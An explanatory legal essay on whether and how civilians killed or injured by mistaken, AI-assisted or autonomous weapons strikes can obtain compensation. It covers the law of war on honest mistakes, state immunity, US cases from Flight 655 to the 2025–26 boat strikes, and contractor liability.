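# Compensation for Civilians Harmed by Autonomous and AI-Assisted Weapons When Lawsuits Are Barred

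## What does the law owe a civilian harmed by a mistaken strike?

In February 2024 a US air strike in al-Qaim, an Iraqi town near the Syrian border, killed Abdul-Rahman al-Rawi, a 20-year-old student who was standing beside a parked car. Almost a year later the Pentagon sent his family a letter of condolence. It sent no money, according to his brother's account in Airwars' *The first civilian confirmed killed in an AI-assisted strike?* (2026).

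Civilians harmed in war can be compensated through a court award, an administrative claim or an ex gratia payment, which is money a government gives without admitting a legal duty to pay. Most victims receive none of these. Haim Abraham's *Tort Liability for Belligerent Wrongs* (2019) notes that most legal systems deny civilians a right to compensation for wartime losses. Immunity rules also stop nearly every lawsuit against the state that fired. Militaries now use software to find and rank targets, which adds a new source of error. Whether a state owes a family anything depends first on the law of war, also called international humanitarian law, which is the set of international rules on the conduct of armed conflict.

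### Three kinds of harm

Strikes harm civilians in three legally different ways. A deliberate attack on people the attacker knows are civilians is a war crime. In a misidentification, the attacker hits a civilian or a civilian object, such as a house, mistaking it for a military target. Incidental harm, or collateral damage, comes from an attack on a real military target, as when a missile destroys an ammunition truck and the blast also destroys the flat next door.

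A US drone strike in Kabul in August 2021 killed an aid worker and nine other civilians, seven of them children. The crew mistook the aid worker for an Islamic State operative with explosives in his car. Hathaway and Khan (2024), in *“Mistakes” in War*, describe how analysts had interpreted ordinary acts as signs of a threat: the driver loaded a package gently and stopped at a Taliban checkpoint, and someone shut a gate behind the car.

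Such errors are more common than the official count suggests. Azmat Khan, a journalist, sued the Pentagon and obtained more than 1,300 of its civilian harm assessments, the internal reviews in which a military decides whether its operation probably harmed civilians. They concern strikes in Iraq and Syria between 2014 and 2018. The military's own reviewers found misidentification in 4 percent of the cases they accepted as credible. At the strike sites that the New York Times visited, it was a major factor in 17 percent of incidents, and those incidents accounted for nearly a third of the civilian deaths and injuries. Failure to notice civilians at or near the target, which can lead to misidentification or to incidental harm, played a part in 37 percent of the credible cases on the ground and in nearly three-quarters of the deaths and injuries. (One strike can involve both failures.)

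### When a mistake breaks no rule

Three rules govern an attack. Distinction requires the attacker to aim only at fighters and military objects. Proportionality prohibits an attack on a military target if the attacker expects it to cause civilian harm that would be excessive compared with the military advantage. Precautions require whoever plans a strike to do everything feasible to verify that the target is military, choose weapons and methods that keep civilian harm down, and call the strike off if the target turns out to be civilian.

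The rules on attacks all depend on what the attacker knew and did at the time. A strike can therefore be lawful even if it kills twenty people, or criminal even if it kills nobody. *The Conduct of Hostilities, Attack Effects and Criminal Accountability* (2024) starts from the premise that war crimes in the conduct of attacks almost always depend on conduct and hardly ever on result. Civilian deaths are evidence of a possible violation, but they rarely settle whether one occurred.

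Hathaway and Khan set out the view of Marko Milanovic, an international lawyer, that whether an honest mistake breaks the law depends on whether it was reasonable. In 1999 a US bomber destroyed the Chinese embassy in Belgrade because its crew, relying on an outdated map, believed the building was a Yugoslav military supply office. Milanovic thinks this belief was honest but probably unreasonable, since many feasible precautions would have exposed the error. In his view, an unreasonable mistake always breaks the rule on precautions. The 2015 US attack on a Médecins Sans Frontières hospital in Kunduz, Afghanistan, which killed 42 staff and patients, belongs in the same class. No rule expressly covers an attacker who checked everything that could be checked and was still wrong, but Milanovic infers from how the rules fit together that such an attacker has broken none of them.

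Other lawyers disagree. They argue that an attack on civilians breaches the basic rule of distinction whatever the attacker believed, because that rule does not mention intent, while the treaty provisions defining the gravest crimes do so explicitly. Pacholska (2022), in *Military Artificial Intelligence and the Principle of Distinction*, weighs both views and finds modest support in practice for excusing honest and reasonable mistakes. Her best evidence is a 2005 award by the Eritrea-Ethiopia Claims Commission, which judged claims from the two countries' 1998–2000 war. The commissioners found considerable evidence that Eritrean shelling had destroyed civilian property in Ethiopia, but none that Eritrea had meant to hit civilians or had otherwise acted unlawfully. Britain's High Court described distinction in 2017 as a ban on intentional attacks against civilians, and New Zealand's military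 manual protects a commander who honestly mistakes a civilian place for a military one.

Some scholars also argue that states pay for honest mistakes ex gratia because they do not regard such mistakes as violations. Pacholska finds this argument weak because the United States paid the Kunduz victims ex gratia too, although many lawyers consider that attack an obvious violation. The form of a payment therefore does not show whether the strike was lawful.

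If the excuse holds, a family's legal position is weaker the more carefully the attacker prepared, even though the loss is the same. Hathaway and Khan also object to judging each strike as a single event. Many of the errors in the Pentagon's files recurred, such as relying on old intelligence or treating a few seconds of video as proof that no civilians were present. Hathaway, who wrote the article's reform proposals without Khan, argues that the law should focus on the state's duty to correct systems that keep producing the same avoidable mistakes.

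### From breach to reparation

Reparation is the redress that a wrongdoer owes for breaking a legal duty. Under the 2001 articles on state responsibility, drafted by the UN's International Law Commission, a state commits a wrongful act when conduct attributable to it breaches one of its international obligations. Soldiers are organs of their state even when they exceed their orders, so attribution is seldom difficult after an air strike, and claims fail on the question of breach instead.

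A state that commits a breach owes "full reparation", a standard that goes back to a 1928 judgment of the Permanent Court of International Justice. It means restoring what can be restored, paying compensation for the rest and, where appropriate, acknowledging the wrong and expressing regret. Without a breach, the state owes none of this. US Central Command told The Independent, for *AI, a dead student, and US airstrikes* (2026), that it had found no errors in its analysts' vetting before the al-Rawi strike and that its forces had followed the rules of engagement. If that is right, the law did not require the letter the family received.

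Abraham argues that courts should award damages only where the attacker broke the law of war. He compares the losses from a lawful attack to those of a café owner whose customers leave for a new restaurant next door. The owner has been harmed but not wronged, and so cannot demand compensation. Governments can make ex gratia payments after any strike, lawful or not, because these payments do not correct a wrong. For the same reason, a government can pay whatever it likes or nothing at all. Other scholars would give victims of lawful attacks a right to compensation.

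### Whose claim is it?

Even when a breach is beyond doubt, the treaties leave it unclear whether the victim can claim anything. Under Article 3 of the Fourth Hague Convention of 1907, a warring party that violates the rules on land warfare "shall, if the case demands, be liable to pay compensation". Article 91 of Additional Protocol I, a 1977 supplement to the Geneva Conventions that the United States has never ratified, repeats this wording. Neither article specifies who should receive the money.

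The traditional reading is that compensation is owed to the victim's state. Abraham accepts this as current law, under which the two articles and the Commission's 2001 text create duties between governments that benefit civilians at best indirectly. Injured civilians therefore depend on their own government to take up the claim, and it can decline, settle for a lump sum, or waive the claim in a peace treaty. Past settlements support this reading. In a 2012 case between Germany and Italy over Nazi-era crimes, the International Court of Justice reviewed a century of settlements, almost all of which had waived reparations or replaced them with lump sums and set-offs. The court found it difficult to see in that record a binding rule that every individual victim must receive full compensation.

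Supporters of an individual right to reparation rely on newer sources. In 2005 the UN General Assembly adopted the Basic Principles and Guidelines on the Right to a Remedy and Reparation, under which victims of gross human rights violations and of serious violations of the law of war are themselves entitled to reparation. The International Court of Justice has also referred several times to reparation for damage done to individuals, including in its 2004 opinion on the wall Israel built in the occupied West Bank. Human rights treaties give individuals a right to an effective remedy, which some people harmed in war have enforced in court.

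Each of these supports has a weakness. The Basic Principles do not bind states, and Abraham even takes them as a sign that international law itself still operates between states, because they direct governments to give effect to their international obligations through domestic law. Human rights law requires a violation of its own, such as an arbitrary killing, but judges decide whether a killing in war was arbitrary largely by looking at the law of war, so the claimant again faces the question of whether the strike breached that law.

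The dispute over who holds the right matters greatly to victims of deliberate or reckless attacks. But many families lost someone to an honest and reasonable misidentification, or to proportionate incidental harm. Neither involves a breach, so those families would gain nothing even if the individual right exists.

### Autonomous weapons and AI-assisted targeting

An autonomous weapon is one that, once activated, selects and attacks targets without further human action. *Autonomous Weapon Systems and International Humanitarian Law* (Boulanin, Bruun and Goussac, 2021) notes that states have not agreed on a definition, but its own is close to this one, as are those of the Pentagon and the International Committee of the Red Cross. Existing systems select targets by comparing what their sensors detect, such as heat, shape or trajectory, with a library of target patterns that people have defined.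 The ship-mounted guns that shoot down incoming missiles work this way. Because the surroundings help to trigger the weapon, the people who switch it on may not know exactly what it will hit, or when.

In AI-assisted targeting, software detects, ranks or proposes targets, which a person then approves. Pacholska uses an invented case to show how much can depend on that approval. Villagers fleeing an armed group at night approach a military base, carrying machetes for protection. They do not heed the warnings, and the base's defence system flags them as a threat. In one version, the commander asks the sentries to look, they confirm hostile intent, and the commander gives the order to fire. Pacholska finds no breach if no other precaution was feasible, whether the false information came from the software or from the sentries. In the other version, the system fires by itself. Because nobody did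 everything feasible to verify the target, the state has breached the rules on both precautions and distinction, and is responsible through the commander who put the weapon to use.

By her reasoning, the human check that is supposed to protect civilians can also turn an unlawful killing into an excusable one and leave the survivors without a claim. Much then depends on whether the check was real, which outsiders can judge only if someone kept a record. Boulanin and colleagues make traceability a condition of lawful use for autonomous weapons, because nobody can establish a violation if nobody can trace a weapon's effects back to the people responsible.

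The best-documented civilian harms so far involve AI-assisted targeting. *When the U.S. Military Implemented AI, Civilian Deaths Rose* (Shabibi, 2026) reconstructs one from October 2019, when US special forces raided the compound of the Islamic State leader Abu Bakr al-Baghdadi near Barisha, in Syria. Project Maven, the Pentagon's programme for detecting targets in imagery with AI, detected a vehicle that human observers had missed, and the ground commander called in the attack. Three farm labourers were inside, on their way home from an olive press. Two died, and the third, Barakat, lost an arm. The US military rejected his claim of harm and never released the results of a second review.

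In the al-Rawi case, a US official publicly credited Maven with helping to find that night's targets, though the military now says no one can tell whether it played a part in this strike. Israel has used AI on a far larger scale in Gaza. At one stage, its Lavender system marked 37,000 people as potential targets because of apparent links to Hamas, and an intelligence source told journalists of spending about 20 seconds on each, according to Airwars.

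Harm of this kind need not involve a mistake. Israeli intelligence sources cited by Newcastle University (2026) describe a tolerance of up to 100 civilian casualties, and occasionally more, in a strike on a single suspected Hamas fighter. Those casualties would be incidental harm accepted in advance, and the legal question would then be proportionality. *The erosion of humane judgement in targeting* (2026) argues that heavy reliance on computational models can crowd out the contextual judgement that a lawful proportionality decision depends on.

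### Who could pay

Five parties might in principle compensate a civilian after a mistaken strike. Each has a way out.

| Possible payer | Main obstacle |
|---|---|
| The attacking state | It owes reparation only for a breach, and immunity rules block most lawsuits that could prove one. |
| Its ally | It is responsible only if it knowingly assisted a wrongful act, or directed the forces that committed it. |
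| The manufacturer | The treaty duties bind states, and US military contractors have special defences against claims arising from combat. |
| An international fund | No standing fund covers mistaken strikes, so states would have to create one and finance it. |
| The victim's own state | It can claim on the victim's behalf but need not, and it can settle or waive the claim. |

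## Why can victims rarely sue the state that fired?

Abdul-Rahman al-Rawi's family got a letter from the Pentagon but no money. If they sued the United States, they would face sovereign immunity in an American court and foreign state immunity in an Iraqi one. Sovereign immunity prevents anyone from suing a state in its own courts without its consent, and foreign state immunity generally prevents one state's courts from trying another state for its official acts.

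### Suing in the United States

Only Congress can consent to lawsuits against the United States, and judges read the statutes that give this consent narrowly. The main one is the Federal Tort Claims Act of 1946, which makes the government liable for its employees' torts (civil wrongs, such as negligence, for which a court can award damages) much as a private employer would be. A pedestrian hit by an army lorry in Ohio can therefore sue. But the Act keeps immunity in place for a list of exceptions, and three of them together cover almost any air strike.

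The combatant-activities exception bars claims that stem from "combatant activities" of the armed forces or the Coast Guard "during time of war". The leading case is *Koohi v. United States* (1992), a suit over an airliner that a US warship shot down in 1988. The Ninth Circuit, the federal appeals court for the western states, held that a time of war does not require a declaration of war. It also held that combatant activities include tracking and identifying a target as well as firing at it. By that reasoning, the exception also covers the use of software that picks out targets for a crew.

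The foreign-country exception bars "any claim arising in a foreign country". Some lower courts used to allow claims over injuries abroad that resulted from decisions made in the United States. The Supreme Court ended this practice in *Sosa v. Alvarez-Machain* (2004). Men hired by US drug agents had kidnapped a Mexican doctor in Guadalajara, and he argued that his claim arose in California, where the agents had planned the kidnapping. The court held that a claim arises where the injury happens, wherever the government made its mistake. A claim over a death in al-Qaim therefore arises in Iraq, even if the drone crew was in Nevada and engineers trained the targeting software in Virginia. The al-Rawi family's case would probably fail on this ground, before a court considered whether the United States was at war.

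The discretionary-function exception protects the government's policy choices from lawsuits. It applies when a federal employee exercised, or failed to exercise, "a discretionary function or duty", "whether or not the discretion involved be abused". Under *Berkovitz v. United States* (1988), a judge first asks whether a rule specified exactly what the employee had to do. If not, the judge asks whether the choice involved the kind of policy judgment that Congress meant to protect. Courts have applied the exception very broadly. *Can the U.S. Government Be Sued for Wrongful Death*, published by the national security law site Just Security, lists the field-testing of Agent Orange as one protected decision. It also describes *Wu Tien Li-Shou v. United States*, in which a widow sued after a NATO counter-piracy operation attacked a hijacked fishing boat and killed her husband, a fisherman the pirates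 were holding hostage. She lost under both this exception and the political question doctrine.

The political question doctrine keeps courts out of disputes that the Constitution leaves to the president or Congress. In 1998 US cruise missiles destroyed a medicine factory in Sudan that the Clinton administration had linked to Osama bin Laden and chemical weapons. The owners sued, saying the attack was a mistake. In *El-Shifa Pharmaceutical Industries v. United States* (2010), the federal appeals court in Washington refused to assess "the merits of the President's decision to launch an attack". Seven years later, in *Jaber v. United States*, it applied that ruling to reject a suit over a drone strike that killed two Yemenis, one of them an imam who had preached against al-Qaeda. Their relatives had asked only for a declaration that the strike was unlawful.

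Judges disagree about how far the doctrine reaches. The Koohi court thought courts were well able to decide damages claims, since money paid afterwards does not interfere with an operation. Brett Kavanaugh, then a judge on the Washington court, agreed that the factory owners should lose but worried that the majority's approach would expand presidential power. In *Weir v. United States* (2021), a trial judge let Jamaican fishermen sue over conditions on the Coast Guard ships that had held them, but not over the government's dealings with Jamaica about them. The claim over conditions reportedly ended in a financial settlement, according to Just Security.

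A suit that survives all this still needs evidence, and the government can withhold it. The modern state secrets privilege comes from *United States v. Reynolds* (1953), in which the Supreme Court let the air force keep its report on a bomber crash from the widows of three civilians who had died on board. The report, declassified decades later, contained evidence of negligence and very little secret information. Sometimes the privilege ends the case outright. The CIA detained Khaled el-Masri, a German citizen, after mistaking him for a suspect with a similar name. An appeals court dismissed his suit in 2007 because it thought neither side could argue the case without disclosing secrets. In 2019 a trial judge dismissed a suit by Bilal Abdul Kareem, an American journalist who believed US drones were targeting him in Syria, for much the same reason. He lost his appeal on a different ground,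 because he had not plausibly shown that the missiles were American. Strikes that depend on classified software would give the government many occasions to claim the privilege.

Suing the officer who gave the order does not help, because under the Westfall Act of 1988 the government replaces an employee who is sued over acts done on the job, and it keeps its own exceptions to liability. In *United States v. Smith* (1991), a couple blamed an army doctor in Italy for injuries to their newborn child. The Supreme Court held that they could sue neither the doctor, whom the Act protected, nor the government, because the injury had happened abroad. The Act does not bar claims under the Constitution, but the court has grown very reluctant to allow them. In *Hernández v. Mesa* (2020), it refused one to the parents of a Mexican boy whom a US border agent had shot from across the border. In 2014 a judge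 also dismissed claims against former defence secretary Leon Panetta and other officials over drone strikes in Yemen that had killed three American citizens, one of them a 16-year-old whom the government said it had not been targeting.

### Have the boat strike families done better?

Since September 2025 the US military has been destroying boats in the Caribbean and the eastern Pacific that it says carry drugs. The campaign had killed at least 249 people by the start of December 2026, according to a New York Times tally cited in the Grenada Chronicle's *More Than A Year Of U.S. Boat Strikes* (2026). Relatives say several of the dead were fishermen.

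These families start with an advantage over a family in Iraq because the high seas are not a foreign country. A separate statute, the Suits in Admiralty Act of 1920, also allows maritime suits against the government and has no express exception for combat or discretionary decisions.

Chad Joseph, 26, and Rishi Samaroo, 41, died with four other people on 14 October 2025, when a missile hit their boat on its way from Venezuela to Trinidad. Their families say they had been working in Venezuela and were going home. Joseph's mother and Samaroo's sister sued in Boston in January 2026, in *Burnley v. United States*. They relied on the Death on the High Seas Act, which lets relatives recover financial losses, and on the Alien Tort Statute, a 1789 law that allows foreigners to sue in US courts over certain violations of international law.

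In June the government asked the judge to dismiss the case on grounds that had little to do with the strike. The *United States' Memorandum in Support of Its Motion to Dismiss the Complaint* (2026) cites the Suits in Admiralty Act, which allows a suit only in a district where a plaintiff lives or where the ship is. The two women live in Trinidad, and their complaint did not blame a US ship, so on the government's reading no US court could hear their case. Another maritime statute, the Public Vessels Act, lets foreigners sue in any district, but only if their own country would let Americans sue its government in the same way. The government also objected that the women were not yet the legal representatives of the dead men's estates, and mentioned that the case could involve state secrets.

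The judge has not ruled on any of this, because the women amended their complaint, which made the motion to dismiss moot. According to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's docket for *Burnley v. United States*, the case has been on hold since 9 July while proceedings in Trinidad over the two estates continue. Another motion to dismiss is widely expected once they finish.

The government's most likely argument is the discretionary-function exception, according to Just Security. The admiralty statute does not contain this exception, but several appeals courts have read it into the statute, including the one that hears appeals from the Boston court. In January 2026, the Ninth Circuit applied it in *Fiedler v. USA*, a suit over Coast Guard inspections. One judge dissented, arguing that the statute's plain text waives immunity. The combatant-activities exception may be harder for the government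 to invoke. The administration says it is in an armed conflict with drug cartels, but the Koohi court was referring to hostilities with "the military forces of another nation", and cartels are not a nation's military forces.

No other claimants have got further. Sixteen Ecuadorian fishermen are suing over an alleged attack on their boat in March 2026 and several weeks of detention in El Salvador. The Pentagon has denied involvement in the incidents off Ecuador that earlier press reports described. The family of Alejandro Carranza, a Colombian fisherman, has gone to the Inter-American Commission on Human Rights instead, according to the Grenada Chronicle's *Families of Trinidadian men killed in US boat strike demand accountability* (2026). The Commission can find that the United States violated his right to life and recommend a payment, but it cannot force the United States to pay.

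### Iran Air Flight 655

On 3 July 1988, the cruiser USS Vincennes was fighting Iranian gunboats in the Persian Gulf. The United States was protecting oil tankers during the Iran-Iraq War and had been exchanging fire with Iran for months. The Vincennes carried Aegis, a largely automated combat system that tracked aircraft and guided missiles towards them. An Iran Air Airbus took off from Bandar Abbas, an airport that civilian and military planes shared, on a route that passed close to the ship. The crew mistook it for an F-14 fighter and shot it down, killing all 290 people on board.

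The navy's investigation found that Aegis had correctly recorded the airliner as climbing. Sailors reading their displays told the captain that it was descending towards them, and he authorised the shot based on that wrong report.

Heirs of some of the dead sued the government for negligence and the makers of Aegis for defective design. The Ninth Circuit rejected the argument that the case raised a political question, citing a 1900 decision in which the Supreme Court ordered the navy to return two fishing boats it had seized during the Spanish-American War. But it ruled against the plaintiffs on immunity grounds.

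The plaintiffs argued that 1988 was not a time of war because Congress had declared none. The judges replied that Congress had not declared war in Korea, Vietnam or the Gulf War of 1991 either. In their view, a time of war exists when the executive deliberately commits US forces to "an organized series of hostile encounters on a significant scale" with another country's military, and the 1988 fighting in the Gulf met that test. The plaintiffs also argued that the Public Vessels Act, which governs suits over naval ships, contains no exception for combat. The court read one into the Act because most claims about warships fall under it, so without the exception Congress's decision to protect "naval forces" would have had almost no effect.

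The judges went further than the case required. The outcome would have been the same, they wrote, if the navy had shot the airliner down on purpose. It did not matter whether those who choose a target act wisely or foolishly, or "whether the missiles we employ turn out to be 'smart' or dumb". Only the nature of the act counts. A plaintiff who could prove exactly how a targeting system had gone wrong would therefore gain nothing against the government. (The claims against the manufacturers failed because the court held that the exception displaced them too.)

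Most of the families were still paid eventually, because a state took up their claim. Under what lawyers call diplomatic protection, a government treats an injury to its citizens as an injury to itself and pursues the state responsible. The Iranian government's *Memorial of the Islamic Republic of Iran* (1990) records that Iran applied to the International Court of Justice on 17 May 1989. The court can hear a case only if both states have consented in some form, so Iran relied on civil aviation treaties that both countries had joined. The US government contested the court's jurisdiction, but it also stressed in its pleadings that it had immediately announced its intention to compensate the families. One of the Koohi judges noted in 1992 that the US government had paid passengers' estates while taking care not to acknowledge wrongdoing.

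The court never decided the case because the two governments settled in February 1996. The United States agreed to pay $131.8 million, of which $61.8 million was for the families of the 248 Iranians on board, at $300,000 for each victim who had earned a wage and $150,000 for each who had not. The remaining $70 million settled unrelated banking claims. The United States expressed deep regret but again admitted no liability, so even this payment, made to end a lawsuit between states, was ex gratia.

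The families waited more than seven years, and their compensation depended on a government willing to sue and a treaty that arguably gave a court jurisdiction. No such treaty covers a strike on land. The United States withdrew its general consent to the court's jurisdiction in the 1980s and later ended its 1955 friendship treaty with Iran, which had been a basis for other cases.

### Suing at home

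A victim who sues at home faces foreign state immunity. The International Court of Justice set out the scope of that immunity in its 2012 judgment in Germany v. Italy. The dispute began with Luigi Ferrini, an Italian whom German forces had deported to forced labour in 1944. In 2004 Italy's highest civil court let him sue Germany because it held that immunity could not protect such grave crimes. Many similar suits followed, and Germany sued Italy at the International Court of Justice.

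By twelve votes to three, the court held that Italy had violated Germany's immunity. Italy had pointed out that many states allow suits over injuries that a foreign state causes on their soil, such as in a road accident involving an embassy car. The court found that this practice did not cover the acts of armed forces during an armed conflict. It also rejected the argument that a state loses its immunity when its crimes are serious enough. Immunity determines which court may hear a case and does not affect whether the conduct was lawful. A judge must also rule on immunity at the start, before anyone has proved the crime that would supposedly remove it. Italy also argued that the Italian victims had no other way to get redress. The court found no rule making immunity depend on that, but it recognised that its judgment might leave some victims with nothing and suggested that the two governments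 negotiate.

Several national courts have since denied states immunity. Italy's Constitutional Court ruled in 2014 that the country's constitution did not allow judges to turn these victims away, and suits against Germany resumed. In 2022, with German property in Rome at risk of a forced sale, the Italian government set up a fund, paid for by Italian taxpayers, to compensate people who had won judgments. Brazil's Supreme Court decided in 2021 that Germany had no immunity from a claim over a fishing boat that a German submarine had sunk in 1943. Courts in Seoul ordered Japan to compensate women whom its army had forced into sexual slavery, first in 2021 and again on appeal in 2023. Ukraine's Supreme Court denied Russia immunity in 2022. These rulings concern atrocities or wars of aggression, so they offer little help to victims of an honest misidentification. Even victims who win a judgment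 may still struggle to collect it.

### The Minab case in Tehran

Iranian courts do hear claims against the United States. Since 1996, Congress has let American victims of terrorism sue states that the US government lists as sponsors of terrorism, including Iran. Florida Bulldog (2026) reports that many victims of the 11 September attacks hold large judgments against Iran. Iran responded with a law letting its citizens sue governments that had denied Iran immunity.

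On 24 November 2026 a Tehran court began hearing a civil claim over the missile strike that hit a school in Minab, in southern Iran, on 28 February. Press TV's *Iran vows to 'neither forgive nor forget' as trial probes US massacre* (2026) puts the dead at 168, and its *'They never came home'* (2026) reports that bereaved families and survivors described the attack to the judge. Press TV belongs to the Iranian state, and only state media seem to have covered the hearing, so outsiders cannot tell how the court handled the evidence. The strike itself is better documented. The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026) reported in July that the school had been on a US target list, that the United States had not accepted responsibility, and that after more than four months the Pentagon had published nothing from its own investigation.

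The families will very probably win, because Iranian courts have awarded billions against the United States before. One ordered it to pay more than $4 billion to relatives of assassinated nuclear scientists, a ruling that Asharq Al-Awsat's *Iran Orders US to Pay Compensation for Slain Nuke Scientists* calls largely symbolic. Another awarded $22 billion in 2025 over alleged American support for the protests of 2022. Iran International's *Iran court fines US $22 billion over Woman, Life, Freedom protests* (2025), from a British-based broadcaster critical of the Iranian government, explains that courts abroad do not enforce such judgments. A foreign court that did would risk violating American immunity. In the German case, Italian courts had also agreed to enforce a Greek judgment against Germany over a wartime massacre, and the International Court of Justice held that this, too, violated Germany's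 immunity.

That leaves American property within Iran's reach. In Press TV's *Iranian courts demand US pay $290 billion for decades-long hostile actions* (2026), an Iranian judiciary official says Iranian courts have issued judgments worth more than $290 billion against the United States, "some of which have already been enforced". The claim of enforcement may have some basis. In 2024 Iran said it would unload about $50 million of crude from the Advantage Sweet, a tanker it had seized, under a Tehran court order in a suit over US sanctions. But the oil company Chevron had chartered the tanker, so a private business bore the loss rather than the US government.

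Iran says it has also submitted evidence to courts in the United States and four European countries, according to Press TV's *Iran says lawsuits filed in US, four European countries* (2026). The rule from the German case would be an obstacle in Europe, as would the foreign-country exception in the United States.

### Are the reasons for immunity good enough?

The Koohi judges justified the combatant-activities exception partly by the purpose of negligence law. The prospect of paying damages makes people careful, and Congress did not want soldiers to be too careful "when bold and imaginative measures might be necessary". This is a serious argument about a captain with a few minutes to decide whether an aircraft is attacking his ship. But it is weakened by the fact that the law of war already requires attackers to take precautions, and that the Treasury, not the captain, would pay the damages.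 Under Abraham's proposal, a commander who obeyed the law of war would have nothing extra to fear. The argument is weaker still for decisions that people make at a desk months before any shooting, such as how much error to tolerate in a target-detection model or how often to refresh a list of protected sites. Other scholars whom Abraham cites argue, conversely, that a state that never pays for civilian losses has less reason to avoid them.

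The judges also thought it odd to compensate the few people harmed by negligence when war harms so many others on purpose. But courts routinely distinguish people who were wronged from the larger number who merely suffered, and Abraham objects that blanket immunity erases this distinction by treating legitimate warfare and illegitimate violence alike. The judges' last reason was that Americans would not want to punish their own servicemen for harming the enemy's population. Ordinary damages are not a punishment, however, and the government itself told the Boston court that plaintiffs cannot get punitive damages from it unless Congress agrees.

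It is harder to say whether judges are competent to assess a strike. Andrew Kleinfeld, who agreed with the result in Koohi but not with all of the reasoning, found it startling that a warship's crew should owe reasonable care to the targets they are firing at, and he would have left the subject to the president. A court would have to assess the strike years later, often from classified material and without access to the site. But militaries investigate their own strikes under some of the same limits, and courts routinely judge police shootings and surgical errors that happened in seconds.

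Foreign state immunity has a separate justification. States are legally equal, so none may judge another, and governments can end a war more easily if thousands of private lawsuits do not continue after the peace treaty. Immunity leaves victims dependent on their own government to press a claim, as the Flight 655 families were, and some governments are too weak to do so or too close to the state that fired. Abraham supports lawsuits but accepts that another mechanism might be preferable if courts proved worse in practice at correcting these wrongs.

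## Can victims sue the company that built the system?

Companies have no sovereign immunity of their own, and the Federal Tort Claims Act does not cover contractors, so a firm that sells targeting software to the Pentagon needs another legal basis for protection. When relatives of people killed on Flight 655 sued the makers of Aegis, the Ninth Circuit extended the Act's combatant-activities exception to the companies.

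The company's main defence is preemption, the rule that federal law displaces state law where the two conflict. In the United States, negligence and defective design are mostly matters of state law, so a victim whose claim is preempted usually has no other basis to sue. Congress can preempt claims expressly, as it did for contractors who test atomic weapons. It has passed no general statute doing so for companies that supply weapons or work in war zones, so judges have had to decide how much protection to infer.

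### The escape hatch

In April 1983 a Marine Corps helicopter crashed off Virginia during a training exercise. The co-pilot, David Boyle, survived the impact but drowned because he could not get out. His father sued the manufacturer, Sikorsky, arguing that the escape hatch was useless under water because it opened outwards against the pressure. A jury awarded him $725,000.

In *Boyle v. United Technologies Corp.* (1988), the Supreme Court ruled five to four that a manufacturer of military equipment is not liable under state law for design defects if the government approved reasonably precise specifications, the equipment conformed to them, and the manufacturer warned the government of any dangers that it knew about and the government did not.

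The majority based its reasoning on the discretionary-function exception. If officers choose a hatch that opens outwards, nobody can sue the government over that choice. If families could sue the manufacturer instead, it would either refuse to build the design or raise its price, and the government would bear the cost of a decision the Act was meant to protect. The warning condition keeps suppliers from benefiting by staying silent about a risk.

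The justices also described purchases the defence would not cover. An officer who orders a stock helicopter by model number has not chosen which way its hatch opens, so the maker stays liable. The same goes for an air conditioner when the contract specifies only its cooling capacity, because the maker can meet the contract and still include any safety feature state law requires.

### Abu Ghraib

*Saleh v. Titan* (2009) extended this reasoning to combat zones. Iraqis who alleged abuse at Abu Ghraib, a US-run prison near Baghdad, sued the companies that supplied its interpreters and interrogators. No specification had called for abuse, so the companies could not rely on Boyle's three conditions. Two of the three judges who heard the case at the federal appeals court in Washington relied on the combatant-activities exception instead. They ruled out tort claims against any contractor "integrated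 into combatant activities over which the military retains command authority", even one that had broken the military's own rules, because they thought any state tort duty on a battlefield conflicted with federal policy. Merrick Garland dissented, arguing that the contracts resembled the one for the air conditioner. The Fourth Circuit, the federal appeals court for Virginia and its neighbours, later adopted the majority's rule.

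Other former prisoners sued CACI, the company that had supplied the interrogators, in 2008. They brought 20 claims under state law and the Alien Tort Statute, but after 16 years and five appeals only two remained, both under the Alien Tort Statute, according to the Transnational Litigation Blog's *Fourth Circuit Affirms $42 Million Jury Verdict in Abu Ghraib Case*. The first jury could not agree. In November 2024 a second jury found CACI liable for conspiring to torture and mistreat a school principal, a fruit vendor and a journalist, and awarded each $14 million. Theirs was the only suit by torture victims of the post-2001 wars to reach a trial, according to the Center for Constitutional Rights' *Following Radical Supreme Court Ruling, Appeals Court Strikes Down Historic Verdict* (2026), a statement from the plaintiffs' lawyers. The Fourth Circuit upheld the verdict in March 2026.

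The verdict stood for another five months. In June the Supreme Court decided *Cisco Systems, Inc. v. Doe* (2026), a case about a technology supplier. The plaintiffs said that Cisco had built surveillance technology that the Chinese government used to identify and arrest them for their religious beliefs. The majority held that courts may not create new claims under the Alien Tort Statute for violations of international law. It also held that the Torture Victim Protection Act of 1991, which lets victims sue their torturers, does not allow suits against those who merely assisted.

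On 28 August 2026, the Fourth Circuit reversed the verdict in *Al Shimari v. CACI Premier Technology, Incorporated* and ordered the trial court to dismiss the case. The judges rejected the plaintiffs' argument that their claims resembled piracy, one of three eighteenth-century offences that the Cisco ruling did not affect. The dismissal is "without prejudice", so the plaintiffs could in principle sue again, but the abuse happened in 2003 and a new suit would probably be too late. Cisco also weakens the Alien Tort Statute claim that the two Trinidadian women originally brought over the October 2025 boat strike.

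### Hencely v. Fluor

Another case was reopening claims under state law while Cisco was closing them off under international law. Ahmad Nayeb, a former Taliban member, worked for a subcontractor of the logistics company Fluor in a vehicle yard at Bagram Airfield, then the largest US base in Afghanistan. The military wanted its contractors to hire Afghans and had cleared him despite knowing about his past. Base rules required Fluor to escort him whenever he left his work site, but the company relied on a sign-out system that another Afghan employee ran.

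Nayeb checked out tools he did not need for his job and used them to build a bomb inside the base. On Veterans Day in 2016 he walked around unsupervised for nearly an hour and headed towards a 5K race. Winston Hencely, a 20-year-old soldier, tried to question him, and Nayeb set off his suicide vest. The explosion killed five people, wounded 17 and left Hencely permanently disabled. Army investigators named Fluor's "complacency" and poor supervision as the main contributing factor.

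Hencely sued Fluor for negligence under South Carolina law. The Fourth Circuit rejected the suit under the rule from Saleh, by then known as "battlefield preemption", although it accepted that a court could decide the case without judging any military decision. On 22 April 2026, the Supreme Court threw out that ruling by six votes to three in *Hencely v. Fluor Corp*.

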